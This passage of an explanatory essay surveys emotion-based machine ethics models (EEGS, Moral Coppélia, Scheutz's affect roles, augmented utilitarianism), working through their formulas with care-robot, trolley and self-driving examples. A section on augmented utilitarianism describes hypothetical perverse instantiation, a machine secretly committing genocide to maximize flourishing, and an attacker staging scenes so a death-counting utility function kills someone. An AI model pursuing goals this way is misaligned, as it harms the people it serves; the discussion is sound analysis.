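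Ojha and colleagues recognize that standards alone can give the wrong answer. They imagine a kind and widely respected man who tries to stab your best friend. Anger is appropriate, even though it goes against your standards for how to treat him. To deal with such cases, they include the strength of the emotion in the formula. But the formula multiplies strength by average approval, so if the average approval of anger is negative, stronger anger gets a lower score. The robot could reach anger here only if the attack first changed its standards.

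EEGS starts with no standards and builds them from the way people behave. If someone keeps mistreating the robot, it eventually comes to approve of showing that person anger. Many people behave this way, but a confused patient who hits out at a care robot every morning should not gradually lose his protection from its anger. Ojha and colleagues say the formula captures consequentialist ethics because it includes standards about how other people should treat the person. That seems doubtful, because the formula includes no forecast of what will happen to anybody.

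Regulation in EEGS produces a single emotion. Ojha and colleagues leave other designers to connect that emotion to a robot's decisions, so EEGS alone doesn't determine whether a robot obeys the nurse.

### What the EEGS test measured

Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2017), in *A Domain-Independent Approach of Cognitive Appraisal Augmented by Higher Cognitive Layer*, compared human answers with those of an earlier version of EEGS that had eight emotions. Four people who didn't know the purpose of the research wrote six scenarios containing 48 exchanges. One scenario was about a woman with dementia and her nurse. The researchers randomly divided 153 respondents into two groups. One group rated how positive or negative each action would seem to the person on the receiving end, and these ratings became the program's input. The other group rated how likely that person was to be feeling each of the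 eight emotions.

For each exchange, the researchers ranked the emotions by the second group's ratings and measured how far down the ranking the program's choice fell. They tried three ways of choosing one emotion.

| Method | Average distance from people's first choice | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest emotion | 2.42 places | 2 |
| Blend of all emotions | 2.31 places | 2 |
| Ethical reasoning | 2.08 places | 1 |

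Ethical reasoning came closest, but it beat the method of taking the strongest emotion by only a third of a place, about the standard error of either average over 48 exchanges. All three methods picked one of people's top three emotions in roughly 70% of cases. This is moderately good evidence that a program can derive a plausible emotion from a single good-or-bad rating, but weak evidence that the ethical layer helps.

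The test also doesn't quite fit that layer's purpose, because regulation is supposed to find an emotion that is acceptable to express, whereas the respondents estimated what somebody would feel. For example, an observer who says a coworker is angry can be right even though the coworker is regulating her anger well by hiding it.

### Affective tags on remembered events

EEGS needs people to rate each action before it can react. *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) proposes that an agent could base its reactions on its own past. It would store every event with a tag, a set of numbers for the emotions that accompanied it. In a new situation, the agent first computes emotions from its current needs. It then retrieves the most similar events from memory, combines their tags with the current emotions, and uses the result to suggest actions, which a slower planner can examine.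 Afterwards, it compares the outcome with what it expected and stores the new event with its own tag.

Suppose the care robot remembers three patients whom staff strapped into bed at night. Two panicked, and those events are tagged −0.9 and −0.7. The third slept, and that event is tagged +0.1. The average is −0.5, so the robot looks for an alternative, such as sitting with the patient. It does this without a rule about restraint or a detailed simulation of the patient's night.

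This resembles the stored aversion to pushing, except that the value is attached to a whole situation instead of a kind of movement. The robot could therefore learn that straps are bad for frightened patients but fine for one who has asked for them. As with the aversion, the result depends on what counts as similar. A robot that matched events by room and time of day would apply the wrong emotional values to new situations. Borotschnig warns that such shortcuts can mislead an agent, particularly in hostile or fast-changing surroundings, and that they save little time if searching the memory is slow.

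It also matters whose needs produce the tags. A robot that needs to finish its tasks might tag a successful restraint as pleasant because the patient stopped getting up. Borotschnig suggests that designers could add an "emotional conscience", which would produce negative states whenever the agent departed from prosocial behavior. Someone would then have to define prosocial behavior for the agent. Borotschnig includes pseudocode but presents the proposal as a thought experiment, not as a system to build as it stands.

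### Is the emotion redundant?

A skeptic can object that in all these designs the moral judgment is complete before any emotion appears. The care robot registered remorse mainly because its designer gave it a standard against holding people down. Without that standard, the remaining 0.2 falls below the threshold and the robot registers no remorse. One line of code can also flag any act that breaks a standard by more than 0.5, with no emotion involved. The objection is especially hard to answer for EEGS, because people rate the action before the program appraises it.

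Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, show how much a designer can do without an emotion-like variable. Their simulated rescue vehicle is ordered to save one of five victims and may come across others on the way. Each victim has a deadline, and driving through a hazard zone breaks a rule. The most elaborate of the five versions they programmed, the "dutiful" agent, detours to save another victim only if that victim is outside the hazard zones and the detour both leaves enough time to save the assigned victim and raises a utility score that rewards rescues and penalizes deaths and delay.

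They ran every version through the same 1,000 random scenarios. The figures below come from the runs in which crossing a hazard zone broke the rule but took no extra time.

| Agent | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|
| Follows the order and nothing else | 100% |
| Order and utility | 63% |
| Order and hazard rule | 81% |
| Order, utility and hazard rule | 51% |
| Dutiful: all of these and the commitment check | 81% |

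The commitment check raised the figure from 51% to 81%. The dutiful agent also saved more people overall, 1.54 per scenario compared with 1.36 for the same agent without the check. The check was a yes-or-no test, so these gains did not require anything like loyalty or guilt about a broken promise.

In the same results, the agent that ignored the hazard rule always saved its assigned victim, while the dutiful agent failed in 19% of scenarios, even though entering a hazard zone had no practical downside in these runs. Most people would presumably want the vehicle to break the rule. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues did not survey people about this, and the program has no way to register such an objection. An emotion computed from the same rule would not register it either and would only make the vehicle less likely to enter the zone.

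### Speed, attention and priority

Defenders of affect usually respond by dropping the claim that it adds moral knowledge and arguing instead that it helps agents use limited time and information. In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz poses the challenge more generally, asking why we should add an ill-defined emotion when we already know the best algorithm for a problem. He answers that agents often don't know the costs and probabilities the algorithm needs, or can't work them out in time. He lists twelve possible roles for affect, including raising an alarm, directing attention, reordering goals and controlling what the agent remembers.

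One of his examples is a robot that needs directions in a noisy place where it often fails to understand speech. It keeps a running level of negative affect, N, which starts at 0 and rises with each failure. With no positive affect, the value of asking again is

value = (1 − N²) × probability of success × benefit − cost

Suppose the robot assumes a 50% chance of success, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, and each failure moves N halfway toward 1.

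| Failures so far | N | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.83 |

After three failures the robot stops asking, without measuring how noisy the place is. But the signal is crude because failures at unrelated tasks also raise N, so a stuck wheel could make the robot less likely to ask for directions. Scheutz calls such a mechanism a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for accurate records of what works.

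He argues that a fair comparison has to divide performance by the resources used to achieve it. In his group's simulations of agents that compete for food, simple planning was not worthwhile, especially once the researchers counted the processing it required. Fear-like states evolved readily, but anger-like ones did not. These results support the claim about efficiency, but the agents were only trying to survive and reproduce, so the simulations don't test whether affect makes a machine's choices more acceptable to people.

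The best argument for using affect in moral decisions is probably that it directs attention. A care robot might have hundreds of rules and a third of a second to consult some of them. If the robot attaches a strong negative feeling to a frightened face, that feeling can bring the rule about consent forward before the robot restrains the patient. The moral content is still all in the rule, but the rule only helps if the robot consults it in time. In a machine, a number that marks the face as bad and urgent is affect in the sense used here, so a skeptic who says an ordinary priority number would do the same job is mostly disagreeing about the word. Scheutz's method offers a way to test whether affect helps, by giving two care robots the same rules, letting only one use affect to decide which to check first, and counting how often each misses a rule that applied.

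## One score from morality, utility and emotion: Moral Coppélia

EEGS produces an emotion but leaves other designers to connect it to a decision. Between 2012 and 2014, a group around Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn at VU University Amsterdam built a program that makes this connection. It scores each action on its morality, its usefulness to the agent and how the agent expects to feel afterwards, then takes a weighted sum of the three scores. *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, presents the program as able to handle the emotional difference between the switch and footbridge cases. A moral score alone, like a count of deaths, gives the same answer in both cases.

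The moral component is built into an older program, Silicon Coppélia, which simulates how an agent comes to like or dislike the person it is dealing with.

### The morality score

The program treats four principles of medical ethics as goals. Autonomy means that patients decide for themselves, non-maleficence means doing no harm, beneficence means doing good, and justice means treating people fairly. For each action, the program holds a belief between −1 and 1 about how far the action serves or obstructs each goal. It multiplies each belief by the goal's weight and adds the results:

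morality(action) = sum over all goals of (belief × weight)

Expected utility has the same form but uses the agent's own goals, such as finishing a task.

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, tested an early version that left out justice. They gave autonomy a weight of 1, non-maleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52. They give no reason for the exact weights, but the order follows what they take to be a consensus in medical ethics. On this view, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment only if the patient is not fully autonomous and the refusal would either harm them or deprive them of a large benefit.

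The six test cases in Moral Coppélia came from a 1989 book by the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. In each case a patient refuses treatment, and the health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

| Reason for refusing, and what is at stake | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear of medicines; he will probably die | 0.76 | −0.76 | try again |
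| Long-standing religious belief; he will probably die | 0.76 | −0.26, raised to 1.74 | accept |
| The same belief; mild complications | 0.13 | 0.37, raised to 2.37 | accept |
| False rumors about the drug; relief of some symptoms | −0.24 | 0.24 | accept |
| Denial that he has cancer; a few months of life | 0.13 | −0.13 | try again |
| Resignation to a facial growth; a much better life | 0.02 | −0.02 | try again |

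These scores come from the formula. A few differ slightly from the published ones, but the verdicts are the same. The program's verdicts matched the ethicists' in all six cases.

In the second case, the formula alone would have had the health worker press the religious patient to take the drug, so Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy. They note that the other five cases did not need the rule, but with these beliefs, no choice of weights could have made it unnecessary. Without the rule, if autonomy has a weight of 1, the program accepts the religious refusal only when the other two weights add up to less than 0.75, and tries again with the man who denies his cancer only when they add up to more than 1. Pontier and Hoorn cite earlier researchers who had objected that simple weights cannot capture how moral duties relate to each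 other, and their own cases support this objection.

The 2 extra points outweigh the most severe harm on the scale, so the rule works as a veto against overriding a fully autonomous patient. The program has this veto before emotion enters the calculation.

Getting all six cases right is less impressive than it sounds. The beliefs also came from the ethicists' analysis, so the ethicists supplied most of the input as well as the right answers. The last case comes out right only if beneficence has a weight above 0.5, and its weight of 0.52 seems to have been chosen with the cases in view. A fair test would keep the weights and use new cases.

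A program that agrees with ethicists also can't necessarily predict what people will reject. Pontier and Hoorn suspect that most laypeople might question the religious patient's refusal of a drug that would save his life. They also point out that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same numbers as that refusal. The program would therefore approve it with the full bonus, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries.

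### Coercion that restores autonomy

Autonomy carried so much weight that the group later gave it a formula of its own. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by others, and positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice:

autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy. Every quantity runs from 0 to 1.

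In an invented case, an addicted man refuses treatment. He is well informed (0.9), but his cognitive functioning (0.5) and reflection (0.4) are poor, so his positive autonomy, the product of the three, is 0.18. If everybody leaves him alone, his negative autonomy is 1 and his overall autonomy is 0.18. Compulsory treatment might lower his negative autonomy to 0.6 and his overall autonomy to 0.11. If the treatment raises his cognitive functioning to 0.9 and his reflection to 0.8, his overall autonomy will be 0.65 once the clinic releases him. A program that compares his autonomy over only the next month would leave him alone, while one that compares it over the next year would favor treatment.

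*Moral Coppélia* describes applying this version to Dutch court cases about medical coercion, where long-term positive autonomy sometimes outweighed short-term negative autonomy. *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* reports that the program matched the judge's decision in a number of these cases. Someone still has to estimate all six quantities for every option, including how well a treatment will work. The match depends on the quality of these estimates, and an optimistic one can justify a great deal of coercion.

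### Adding the agent's expected mood

None of this separates the footbridge from the switch. For that, Pontier and colleagues added a term for the emotional state the agent expects to be in after acting. The agent holds beliefs about how much of each emotion an action will produce, and blends each belief with its present emotion:

expected emotion = (1 − β) × believed effect of the action + β × current emotion

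The persistence factor β sets how much of the current emotion carries over. The agent also has a desired level for each emotion, and the emotional score falls as the expected levels move away from the desired ones:

emotional score = 1 − weighted sum of the gaps between desired and expected emotions

A score near 1 means that the agent expects to feel much as it would like to. The last step combines everything into what the designers call expected satisfaction:

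expected satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × expected utility + w₃ × emotional score

The agent takes the action with the highest total.

An invented example shows how this can reproduce the usual answers to the two trolley cases. The example leaves out the agent's own utility and gives morality and emotion a weight of 0.5 each. Saving the five scores 0.7 on morality, however the agent does it, and doing nothing scores 0.4. Pushing scores 0.1 on emotion because the agent expects to find it horrible, and every other option scores 0.5.

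| Option | Morality | Emotional score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Push the man | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The agent throws the switch (0.60 against 0.45) and refuses to push (0.40 against 0.45). If more people were on the track and the morality of pushing rose to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, pushing would score 0.50 and the agent would do it, although it would expect to feel just as bad as before. The aversion lowers the score for pushing but doesn't rule it out, and in this example the agent pushes once the moral score of pushing passes 0.8.

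The result also depends on the weight given to emotion. With the original moral score of 0.7, the agent pushes the man if the weight of emotion is below about 0.43. If the weight is above 0.6, the agent does not push him even with a perfect moral score of 1, because the score cannot keep growing with the number of lives saved. The program that counted deaths had no such limit. A designer who puts every consideration on a scale from 0 to 1 may therefore create a veto unintentionally.

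A designer who wants a low emotional score to act more like a veto could multiply the scores, as the autonomy formula does, so that a zero in any factor makes the total zero. If the total were the moral score times the emotional score, pushing with a moral score of 0.9 would score 0.09 and doing nothing would score 0.20. Even with a moral score of 1, pushing would score only 0.10. Pontier and colleagues multiply where they think one missing factor ruins the whole, as when a patient has no information, and they evidently did not think of emotion this way.

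### Where the low number comes from

The agent in the example refuses to push the man because the designer set the value for pushing to 0.1. If the designer had assigned 0.1 to the switch instead, the agent would have pushed the man and left the switch alone. Reproducing two known answers therefore shows only that a weighted sum can represent the difference between the cases. To flag a case that nobody has considered yet, the program needs a way to work out the low value itself.

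Pontier and colleagues argue that people react more strongly to the footbridge case because the victim is standing close by, whereas the people on the track are far away. Silicon Coppélia has variables that could model this effect. Its agent develops "involvement" (warm feelings) and "distance" (cold feelings) toward another person, and it prefers actions that are about as kind or as harsh as those feelings. Even mild warmth toward the man on the footbridge would therefore count against pushing him to his death.

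Closeness is a doubtful explanation, though. In Greene's experiments with the pole and the trapdoor, standing near the victim made no significant difference, while personal force did. Federica Alfeo and colleagues later tried to separate closeness from the type of action, and PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* reports that they found distance does play a part. Even so, closeness alone cannot explain Greene's results.

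Others doubt that emotion explains the difference. Horne and Powell (2013), in *More than a feeling*, measured people's emotional reactions to both dilemmas in two experiments and reported that these reactions do not always predict moral judgments. Wilson and Scheutz (2015), in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, built a rival program around the principle of double effect, which is stricter about harm used as a means than about harm that is a side effect. Such a program can distinguish the footbridge case from the switch case without an emotional term. Wilson and Scheutz added empathy afterwards to explain how it shifts the judgments.

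Closeness also leads to favoritism. Pontier and colleagues give the example of a carer who can either feed five patients or help one who needs the toilet. Most people would feed the five, but not if the one patient were their own daughter. This is believable for a parent, but it depends on kinship, not physical distance. It is also an unattractive model for a care robot, which might neglect five patients because it has become attached to a sixth. Pontier and Hoorn had argued that machines could behave better than people partly because people are bad at being impartial, and an involvement variable reduces that advantage.

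### Predicting who would commit a crime

In the group's most ambitious test, 153 people said how likely they would be to make the criminal choice in four scenarios. They also rated how risky the crime seemed and how much fear, worry or other negative feeling the prospect gave them. A personality test measured their honesty-humility, a trait that covers being sincere, modest and unwilling to take advantage of others.

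The researchers then built one simulated agent for each participant. The participant's honesty-humility set the weight of morality in the agent's total. They split the remaining weight between expected utility, which they tied to perceived risk, and the emotional score, which they tied to the negative feelings. They tuned the settings on half the participants and used those settings to predict the choices of the other half.

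The full model predicted the second half better than versions that used only the moral, the rational or the affective factors. This is better evidence than the medical cases provide, because a model whose only advantage is having more settings to adjust will fit the first half better but should predict no better for people whose data were not used to fit it. Pontier and colleagues call the prediction error "relatively low" and say the predictions succeeded "pretty well", but they give no figure for the full model or the other versions, so the advantage could be large or trivial.

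The agents also used the feelings that participants reported, rather than working out emotions from the scenarios. The experiment therefore supports the claim that feelings, calculation and character each help to predict what people say they would do, but it gives no evidence that the agents could predict how anyone would feel about a new crime.

A more basic difficulty with using this result in machine ethics is that the participants estimated their own behavior, and nobody asked them whether it would be right. A model that predicts crime well has to include people's reasons for committing crimes, such as expecting to get away with it. Yet Pontier and colleagues also call the program a "moral stop button" that designers could install in personal assistants. An accurate simulation of a tempted person is a strange choice for that purpose, unless the assistant runs it only to anticipate what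 its owner might do. Pontier and colleagues also have this use in mind, and suggest that a moral reasoner might serve as the better half of a potential offender.

### An exciting theft

The emotional term has the same weakness, because it measures how good the agent expects to feel, and a wrong act can feel good. *Moral Coppélia*'s example of a belief about emotion is that shoplifting will produce excitement at a level of 0.6.

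Suppose the agent's desired level of excitement is 0.6, its present level is 0.2, and β is 0.5. If stealing produces excitement of 0.6, the expected level is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is 0.2 below the desired level, so the emotional score is 0.8. Paying at the till produces no excitement, so the expected level is 0.1 and the score is 0.5. Suppose also that stealing scores 0.3 on morality and paying scores 0.7. The example again leaves out the agent's own utility. All the numbers except the desired level of 0.6 are invented.

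| Option | Emotional score | Total, morality weighted 0.5 | Total, morality weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, the agent pays. An agent modeled on a less honest person, with weights of 0.3 for morality and 0.7 for emotion, steals. In both columns, the emotional term favors the theft and the moral score opposes it. The formula is the same as in the footbridge case, where the emotional term counted against an action that the moral score favored.

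Adding guilt to the model can change this choice. Suppose the agent also believes that stealing produces guilt at a level of 0.8, and its current and desired guilt levels are both zero. With β at 0.5, its expected guilt after stealing is 0.4. If guilt and excitement count equally, the emotional score for stealing falls to 0.7 and the one for paying rises to 0.75. The less honest agent now pays, because paying has an overall score of 0.74 and stealing 0.58. This result depends on the designer deciding that the agent will dislike guilt and expect it after a theft. If the designer includes only excitement and fear of being caught, the agent will have no emotional objection to stealing from a shop without cameras.

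Persistence can weaken even a well-chosen guilt variable. With β at 0.9, the agent's present mood makes up nine-tenths of its forecast, so it expects guilt of only 0.08 after the theft. An agent with long-lasting moods will therefore expect to feel much the same after most actions. Arkin's adaptor at least tied guilt to damage that other people had suffered, whereas Moral Coppélia links guilt to others only if a designer writes that link into the agent's beliefs.

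The useful quantity for a flag would be how other people will react to the act. A designer could keep the formulas and replace the agent's expected mood with a forecast of the victim's or onlookers' feelings. The shop's owner, for example, would not share the agent's excitement. Such a forecast would need its own data and tests, because the experiment with 153 participants recorded how each person felt about their own crime.

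### How much authority the designers gave it

Pontier and Hoorn wanted emotion's influence to depend on the application. They wrote that in a program that advises on medical decisions, moral reasoning should always determine the decision when moral goals conflict, and that ethicists might need to add further rules. They thought it could be better to give morality a bit less weight in a companion robot or virtual character and treat moral goals like any others, partly because audiences enjoy naughty characters and may find morally perfect ones boring.

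That makes sense for a character in a game but is much less convincing for a companion robot, which may spend all day with a lonely or confused person without a nurse in the room. The robot has many chances to pressure that person or betray a confidence, and someone who finds it charming may be slow to object.

In *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*, Hoorn, Baier and colleagues later developed Silicon Coppélia further as a model of relationships. They rebuilt it with fuzzy sets, which let something belong partly to two categories at once, and released the software for others to modify. The agent can now rate the same feature of a person as partly good and partly bad, and be warm and cold toward him at the same time. A variable called Ethics rates how good or bad the other person seems. Together with looks, realism and usefulness, this rating influences how satisfied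 the agent is with him. The agent then chooses whether to approach him kindly, criticize him, avoid him or try to change him.

This is a reasonable account of how people treat each other, but it makes an agent's conduct toward a person depend on its opinion of them. In one of the simulations by Hoorn and colleagues, when the agent's goals had low priority, its biases drove its decisions. If such an agent came to dislike a patient, it would treat him worst in routine matters, where it has no strong goal that would make it treat him well anyway.

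## Writing affect into the utility function: augmented utilitarianism

Moral Coppélia adds the agent's expected mood to a separate moral score. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposes a more thorough change, in which the utility function that the machine maximizes models how people react to the machine's actions. Emotion is therefore part of the calculation rather than a separate alarm that interrupts it.

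### Scoring the whole transition

A utility function is a formula for scoring options, and the one in classical utilitarianism scores only the state of the world that results. If s is the present state, a the action and s′ the state afterwards, the program that counted deaths used

U(s′) = −(number of deaths in s′)

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Aliman and Kester replace this with Uₓ(s, a, s′), which scores the whole transition as a particular person x perceives it. In full:

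Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

Bₓ is the state of the perceiver's body as she feels it, Pₓ is her memory and past experience, and Eₓ is what she senses of her surroundings. The function mₓ combines these with the transition to produce a mental state, such as revulsion mixed with relief, and vₓ turns that state into a number.

The table applies both functions to the trolley cases. The scores for Ana, the perceiver, are invented.

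| Option | Result | U(s′) | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | one dies | −1 | −0.1 |
| Push the man | one dies | −1 | −0.6 |
| Do nothing | five die | −5 | −0.5 |

Ana's function can score the first two rows differently because it also receives the action. A machine that maximizes her score throws the switch but doesn't push.

Adding s and a is enough to distinguish the push from the switch, and a designer could do that with a fixed penalty for pushing, without modeling a perceiver. Adding x allows for people who disagree with Ana. Her bodily state does not explain the difference between the cases, because Aliman and Kester assume that Bₓ, Pₓ and Eₓ stay fixed while she scores the options. The difference must come from how mₓ responds to the push, but the formula only lists the inputs to a moral judgment and doesn't specify how they produce it.

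### The regulator and the attacker

Aliman and Kester take their first argument from cybernetics, the study of control systems. According to a 1970 theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A heating controller, for example, has to track how the building gains and loses heat. To avoid violating people's moral intuitions, a machine likewise needs a model of those intuitions. Aliman and Kester add that affect is part of every moral judgment, so a model without affective variables will probably be too simple.

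That last step is the weak one, because a model can use any variables that predict the judgments. Mikhail's analysis of means and side effects, for example, distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case without an affective variable. The argument for including Bₓ is particularly weak. Propranolol, which dampens bodily arousal, did not directly change moral judgments, and disgusting smells barely affect them. A function could probably omit much of the perceiver's bodily state and lose little accuracy, as long as it included the features of the act that people react to.

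The second argument rests on the law of requisite variety, which holds that a system facing many kinds of disturbance needs a sufficient variety of responses. Aliman and Kester imagine an attacker who knows what people find wrong and searches for cases the function misclassifies. The program that counts deaths is easy to exploit, because an attacker who wants it to kill somebody only has to arrange a scene in which killing that person saves two others.

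This is a good argument for including more than outcomes. If people judge two cases differently and the function gives them the same value, it must be wrong about at least one. But the argument doesn't establish which features to add or when to stop, since an attacker facing a function with ten features can look for an eleventh. Aliman and Kester also acknowledge that an attacker could fool the machine's sensors or alter the function itself.

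### Leaving one's own horror out of the sum

Their third argument concerns perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a machine told to make us smile paralyzes our faces into permanent grins. Aliman and Kester argue that stating a better goal might not prevent this. A machine told to maximize a psychological measure of flourishing, one that includes relationships and meaning, might still carry out a secret genocide until the few uninformed people left in later generations all flourish.

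The final state would score very well, although the people who set the goal would be appalled. Aliman and Kester call this the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment", in which people score outcomes as if they were remote observers, leave out their own reactions, and then call the result perverse or repugnant.

"Repugnant" refers to a problem in population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes. Suppose population A has 10 billion people with excellent lives, and population Z has 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living. If an excellent life is worth 100 units of welfare and a barely acceptable one is worth 1, the totals are

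A: 10 billion × 100 = 1,000 billion

Z: 10,000 billion × 1 = 10,000 billion

A utilitarian who maximizes total welfare has to prefer Z, a result the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. A better formula is hard to find because no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of ethical requirements all at once, as Gustaf Arrhenius proved.

Aliman and Kester say that this theorem does not apply to a function that includes the mental states of the people doing the ranking. People today dislike the thought of a policy that leads to Z, so the policy gets a low score. In their reversed case, a population already like Z considers a policy that leads to A. Getting there might require most people to die out or be killed, so A could be the repugnant choice. U(s′) cannot represent that difference because it does not include the starting state.

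The reversed case is a persuasive reason to score transitions, but the claim about the theorem is harder to accept. Suppose one perceiver compares policies that start from the same point and differ only in the population they produce. Her function gives each population a number and so ranks them. If the policies cover all the populations that the theorem considers, her ranking must violate at least one of Arrhenius's requirements. Aliman and Kester could answer that the ranking only describes what she wants and was never meant to satisfy those requirements. That is reasonable, but it gives up the requirements instead of meeting them. In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester make the more modest claim that the theorems are sound but do not make such functions unfeasible.

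The new function avoids the repugnant conclusion as long as people find it repugnant, because it replaces the welfare of future people with the reactions of present people. Adding those reactions to the total would not be enough. Z leads by 9,000 billion units, so if 8 billion people did the ranking, each person's dislike of Z would have to count for more than 1,125 units, over eleven times the value of an excellent life. With replacement, future people count only as far as present people care about them, so a machine using the function would give distant generations no weight if society were indifferent to them.

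### From one perceiver to a whole society

Nobody can score every possible transition, so Aliman and Kester propose an approximation. Society first agrees on how it will judge the finished function, for example by how satisfied people are with the machines over time. It then agrees on a list of measurable factors. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the factors and chooses a curve for each, which settles such things as whether a tenth death matters as much as the first. The machine adds up the results:

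U_total = sum over all people of the sum over all factors of (weight × curve applied to the factor)

Legal rules can restrict the machine's options further, and a panel of experts could stand in for the public. Society would repeat the process at regular intervals, much as it holds elections.

An invented society of three people shows how this works. Deaths are scored −0.2 for one and −1 for five, and killing by bodily force is scored −1 if it happens and 0 if not. Ana and Ben weight the two factors equally, while Carl gives 0.9 to deaths and 0.1 to force.

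| Option | Ana | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| Push the man | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.28 | −1.48 |
| Do nothing | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −1.90 |

On the footbridge, the machine pushes the man. Two of the three people would slightly prefer that it did nothing, but Carl strongly prefers the push. Even a utility function built entirely from people's values can therefore lead the machine to take an action that most of them reject.

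The approximation also gives up much of what was new in the original formula, because it drops the perceiver's body and memory and keeps only her weights and curves. If the society had left bodily force off its list, the push and the switch would again have the same score. Someone has to think of the distinction beforehand, just as with a list of rules.

Aliman and Kester also want to check the function against people's experience. Because people are poor at predicting how they will feel about future events, participants would watch simulations of those events, in films or virtual reality, while researchers measured how pleasant or unpleasant each moment felt. The score is the sum of these feelings over time, so it depends on how the simulation is edited. Suppose a film shows ten seconds of the push, at −0.9 per second, and then sixty seconds of the five workmen with their families, at +0.2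 per second. The total is −9 + 12 = +3, so the push looks acceptable. If the family scenes are cut to thirty seconds, the total is −3.

### A first test with self-driving cars

In 2019, Aliman and Kester left experiments to future work. Kester has since joined a group that applies the framework to self-driving cars. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (December 2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues fitted a function to the choices of 87 people, mostly students, recruited on a university campus. For each of 24 scenarios, participants chose one of two actions for the car or no action. The scenarios varied in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action and environmental damage.

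The function first applies a rule that puts avoiding serious injury or death above everything else. It uses the weighted sum only when both options involve serious harm or neither does. The experiment did not test that rule, because the researchers never mixed serious and minor harm in the same choice. The weighted sums predicted 63.8% of the choices not used to fit them, compared with about half for guessing. Prediction was difficult partly because participants disagreed with each other, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 19% of participants thought the six factors covered everything relevant.

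This is modest evidence that the approximation is workable, but it is not evidence for the full formula, because the function has no input for anyone's bodily state or memories. The accuracy figure also cannot show that the function performs better than one based only on outcomes.

Worryingly, the fitted weights can rank a death above a severe injury. In the first version for life-threatening cases, a severe injury scored 0.45 and a death −0.70, while a severe traffic violation, such as running a red light, scored −1.87 compared with driving legally. With everything else equal, injuring someone severely while running a red light scores 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42, and killing someone while driving legally scores −0.70. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, and 21% said that legality never should. The exact figures are unreliable because many of the weights were strongly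 correlated, which led Gros and colleagues to simplify the model later. Still, a designer who used these weights without checking such cases would have built another calculation that people reject.

### How people react and what is right

Even a utility function that predicted every reaction correctly would face the objection that reactions do not settle what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives the example of concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The premise only describes what people do, so it cannot support a moral conclusion by itself. A designer can close this gap by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues find that premise unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. A designer who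 filters out the bad values is relying on her own principles and should state and defend them.

Consulting experts does not solve the problem. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite research that found professional ethicists' intuitions as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as anyone else's. They want ethical standards to come from principles, with observation supplying the facts, which can include people's preferences. Their main example of what goes wrong when standards come from observation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist abuse. Augmented utilitarianism is far more deliberate, but it also takes its values from what people happen to think.

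In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) describe their framework as "descriptive, non-normative, and explanatory" and present it as an empty scaffold that users fill in with their own moral outlook. This answers the charge of bad logic, because the framework draws no moral conclusions that could be invalid. But the framework also gives no reason to do what the function recommends. If a slaveholding society collected weights only from free people, the function might well recommend returning runaways to their owners, even with the framework working as designed.

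The proposal isn't entirely neutral either. Correcting people's mistaken forecasts of their own feelings is a factual matter, but the 2019 papers also suggest human well-being as the goal, which is a moral choice, though a popular one. The objection has less force against a flag, which only has to predict what people will reject. Augmented utilitarianism lets the predicted reaction determine the whole decision, so whoever installs it explicitly or implicitly supplies the missing moral premise.

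### Reactions that shift, conflict or invite manipulation

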